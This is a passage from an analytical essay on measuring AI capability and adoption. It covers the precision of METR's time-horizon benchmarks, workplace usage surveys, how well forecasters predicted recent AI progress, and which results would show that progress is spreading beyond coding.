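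Real suites can be less informative than their size suggests. METR (2026) reports that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate with its enlarged set of 228 tasks, down from 4.4 times with the original set. By the formula above, the enlarged set was only about as precise as 37 ideal tasks, partly because many of its tasks were so short that a strong model was almost certain to pass.

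Adding tasks doesn't reduce some errors. If the people timed in the second year take 1.5 times as long, a horizon that has doubled will seem to have tripled. Running last year's model on the new tasks would reveal the problem, because its horizon would also seem to have grown by half. Changes in the analysis can also distort the trend. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Comparing figures published before and after the correction would therefore give the wrong growth rate.

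These measurements would mainly require human time. If the 140 tasks take four hours on average and two people do each one, a single round in one domain requires 1,120 hours of skilled work. Two rounds in each of ten domains require 22,400 hours, not counting the time needed to write the tasks. That is a lot for a small nonprofit but very little for an industry in which one data supplier raised $750 million.

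### What adoption figures can add

Official statistics and surveys cover far more of the economy than any benchmark, but they only measure whether people use AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% in computing and publishing. We would expect this pattern if AI were mainly good at coding, but also if it were equally good at everything, because computing firms already have their work in digital form and employ people who like trying new software. A firm also counts as a user whether it has automated its accounts department or has one person drafting emails with a chatbot.

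The share of employees who count as AI users depends on how often they must use it to qualify. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, while 16% used it daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites another study, which Gallup helped conduct, that put weekly use at 28%.

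Kemp also found that frequent users report spending less time searching for information and writing, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. Searching and writing are part of nearly every office job, so this is some evidence that AI is useful beyond coding. But these are self-reports, and the programmers in METR's trial were badly wrong about how much time they had saved. AI users also differ from non-users. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that users describe gains in speed and creativity but are more likely to have had good jobs already.

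Anthropic and OpenAI can see what people ask their models to do. Mertens and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that matched AI conversations to O*NET tasks, which allows comparisons of use across occupations. Such data usually appear as shares, which can mislead. Suppose 40 of 100 conversations are about coding one year and 90 of 300 the next. Coding's share has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the number of coding conversations has more than doubled. Companies also have different customers, so one that sells mainly to programmers would see mostly coding even if its model were excellent at law. Counts of conversations for each occupation, along with the share of users who kept the result, would be more informative.

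Adoption can lag behind ability. The best models are expensive, and a small firm may not save enough on processing invoices to cover the cost. The law may require a licensed person to sign a document or see a patient. An office with a working routine and a busy manager may not try a new tool for years. Enthusiasm can also push adoption ahead of ability. A chief executive may order everyone to use AI, and staff may open the program because their use is tracked but produce little good work with it.

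To separate these cases, we need to measure ability and adoption in the same occupation. If practitioners accept most of a model's work in a blind trial but few firms use it, the obstacle is something other than ability. If many firms use the model for work that fails the trial, they are either overestimating it or treating its output as a first draft. The timing of changes in use also helps. If a price cut on an existing model increases use, cost was the obstacle, whereas if a better model at the same price increases use, ability was at least part of the obstacle.

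Renewals are more informative than first purchases, because a firm that pays again after a year has seen the results. The share of AI output that people use without editing is also more informative, because enthusiasm alone would not raise it for long. Profit is a less direct measure of AI's ability. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The lack of change could mean that AI's work is poor, but competition can also force companies to pass the savings on to customers, and companies pay for new software and training before they see the full benefits.

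### Forecasts by people who doubted the benchmarks

Recent forecasts show that slow progress doesn't follow even if benchmark scores overstate real ability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

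Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and coding. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

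Doubts about a benchmark are no reason to predict low scores on it. Scores should rise faster if companies train towards the test or its answers leak. A sceptic could consistently have predicted both that a model would score 94% on FrontierMath and that it would be of little use to an accountant. Many people seem to have confused predicting the score with predicting how useful a model with that score would be.

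Forecasts of AI revenue and workplace use were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Customers evidently found AI worth paying for, but revenue doesn't show how much of what they paid for was outside coding.

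Cautious forecasts about the wider economy held up. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Two of Todd's five formal forecasts, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, clearly missed. The other three, for time horizons, AI-assisted work and revenue, were within Todd's range or on course to be. This is one person's small sample, but progress surprised Todd most on tasks where a program can mark the answer.

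Time horizons were also easier to predict than they once seemed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits an earlier forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, the forecast looked too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, close to the original median, although they used a new set of tasks.

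### Results that should change people's minds

Someone who believes that progress is narrow should reconsider if time horizons grow at least fourfold in most of a randomly selected set of office domains during a year in which coding horizons grow eightfold. The tasks would have to be new and private, and practitioners in those domains would have to accept more of the models' finished work in blind trials. If this happened only in domains where training data is for sale, progress would have spread beyond coding, but the sceptic would have been right that training on coding wasn't enough to spread it.

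People who believe that progress in coding transfers to other domains should reconsider if neglected domains barely improve for two years while coding improves quickly. The case against transfer would be especially strong if scores in a neglected domain, such as boatyard work, stayed flat until a supplier started selling training exercises for it, and then rose within months. The view that separate training can bring any domain up to a professional standard would be in doubt if a field such as tax, where companies have bought plenty of expert work for training, still fell short after several more generations of models, with practitioners sending back most of the returns a model prepared.

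Some results are weak evidence for or against any of the three accounts. All three predict new coding records. More firms may report using AI because its price fell or because it became fashionable, and a system that succeeds 99% of the time can still make an absurd mistake.

People can find reasons to dismiss almost any result once they have seen it. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed METR's new judgement tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Someone who expects models to fail such tasks can name a date by which success would prove them wrong, while someone who expects success can say what score would count as failure before the evaluators open the results.
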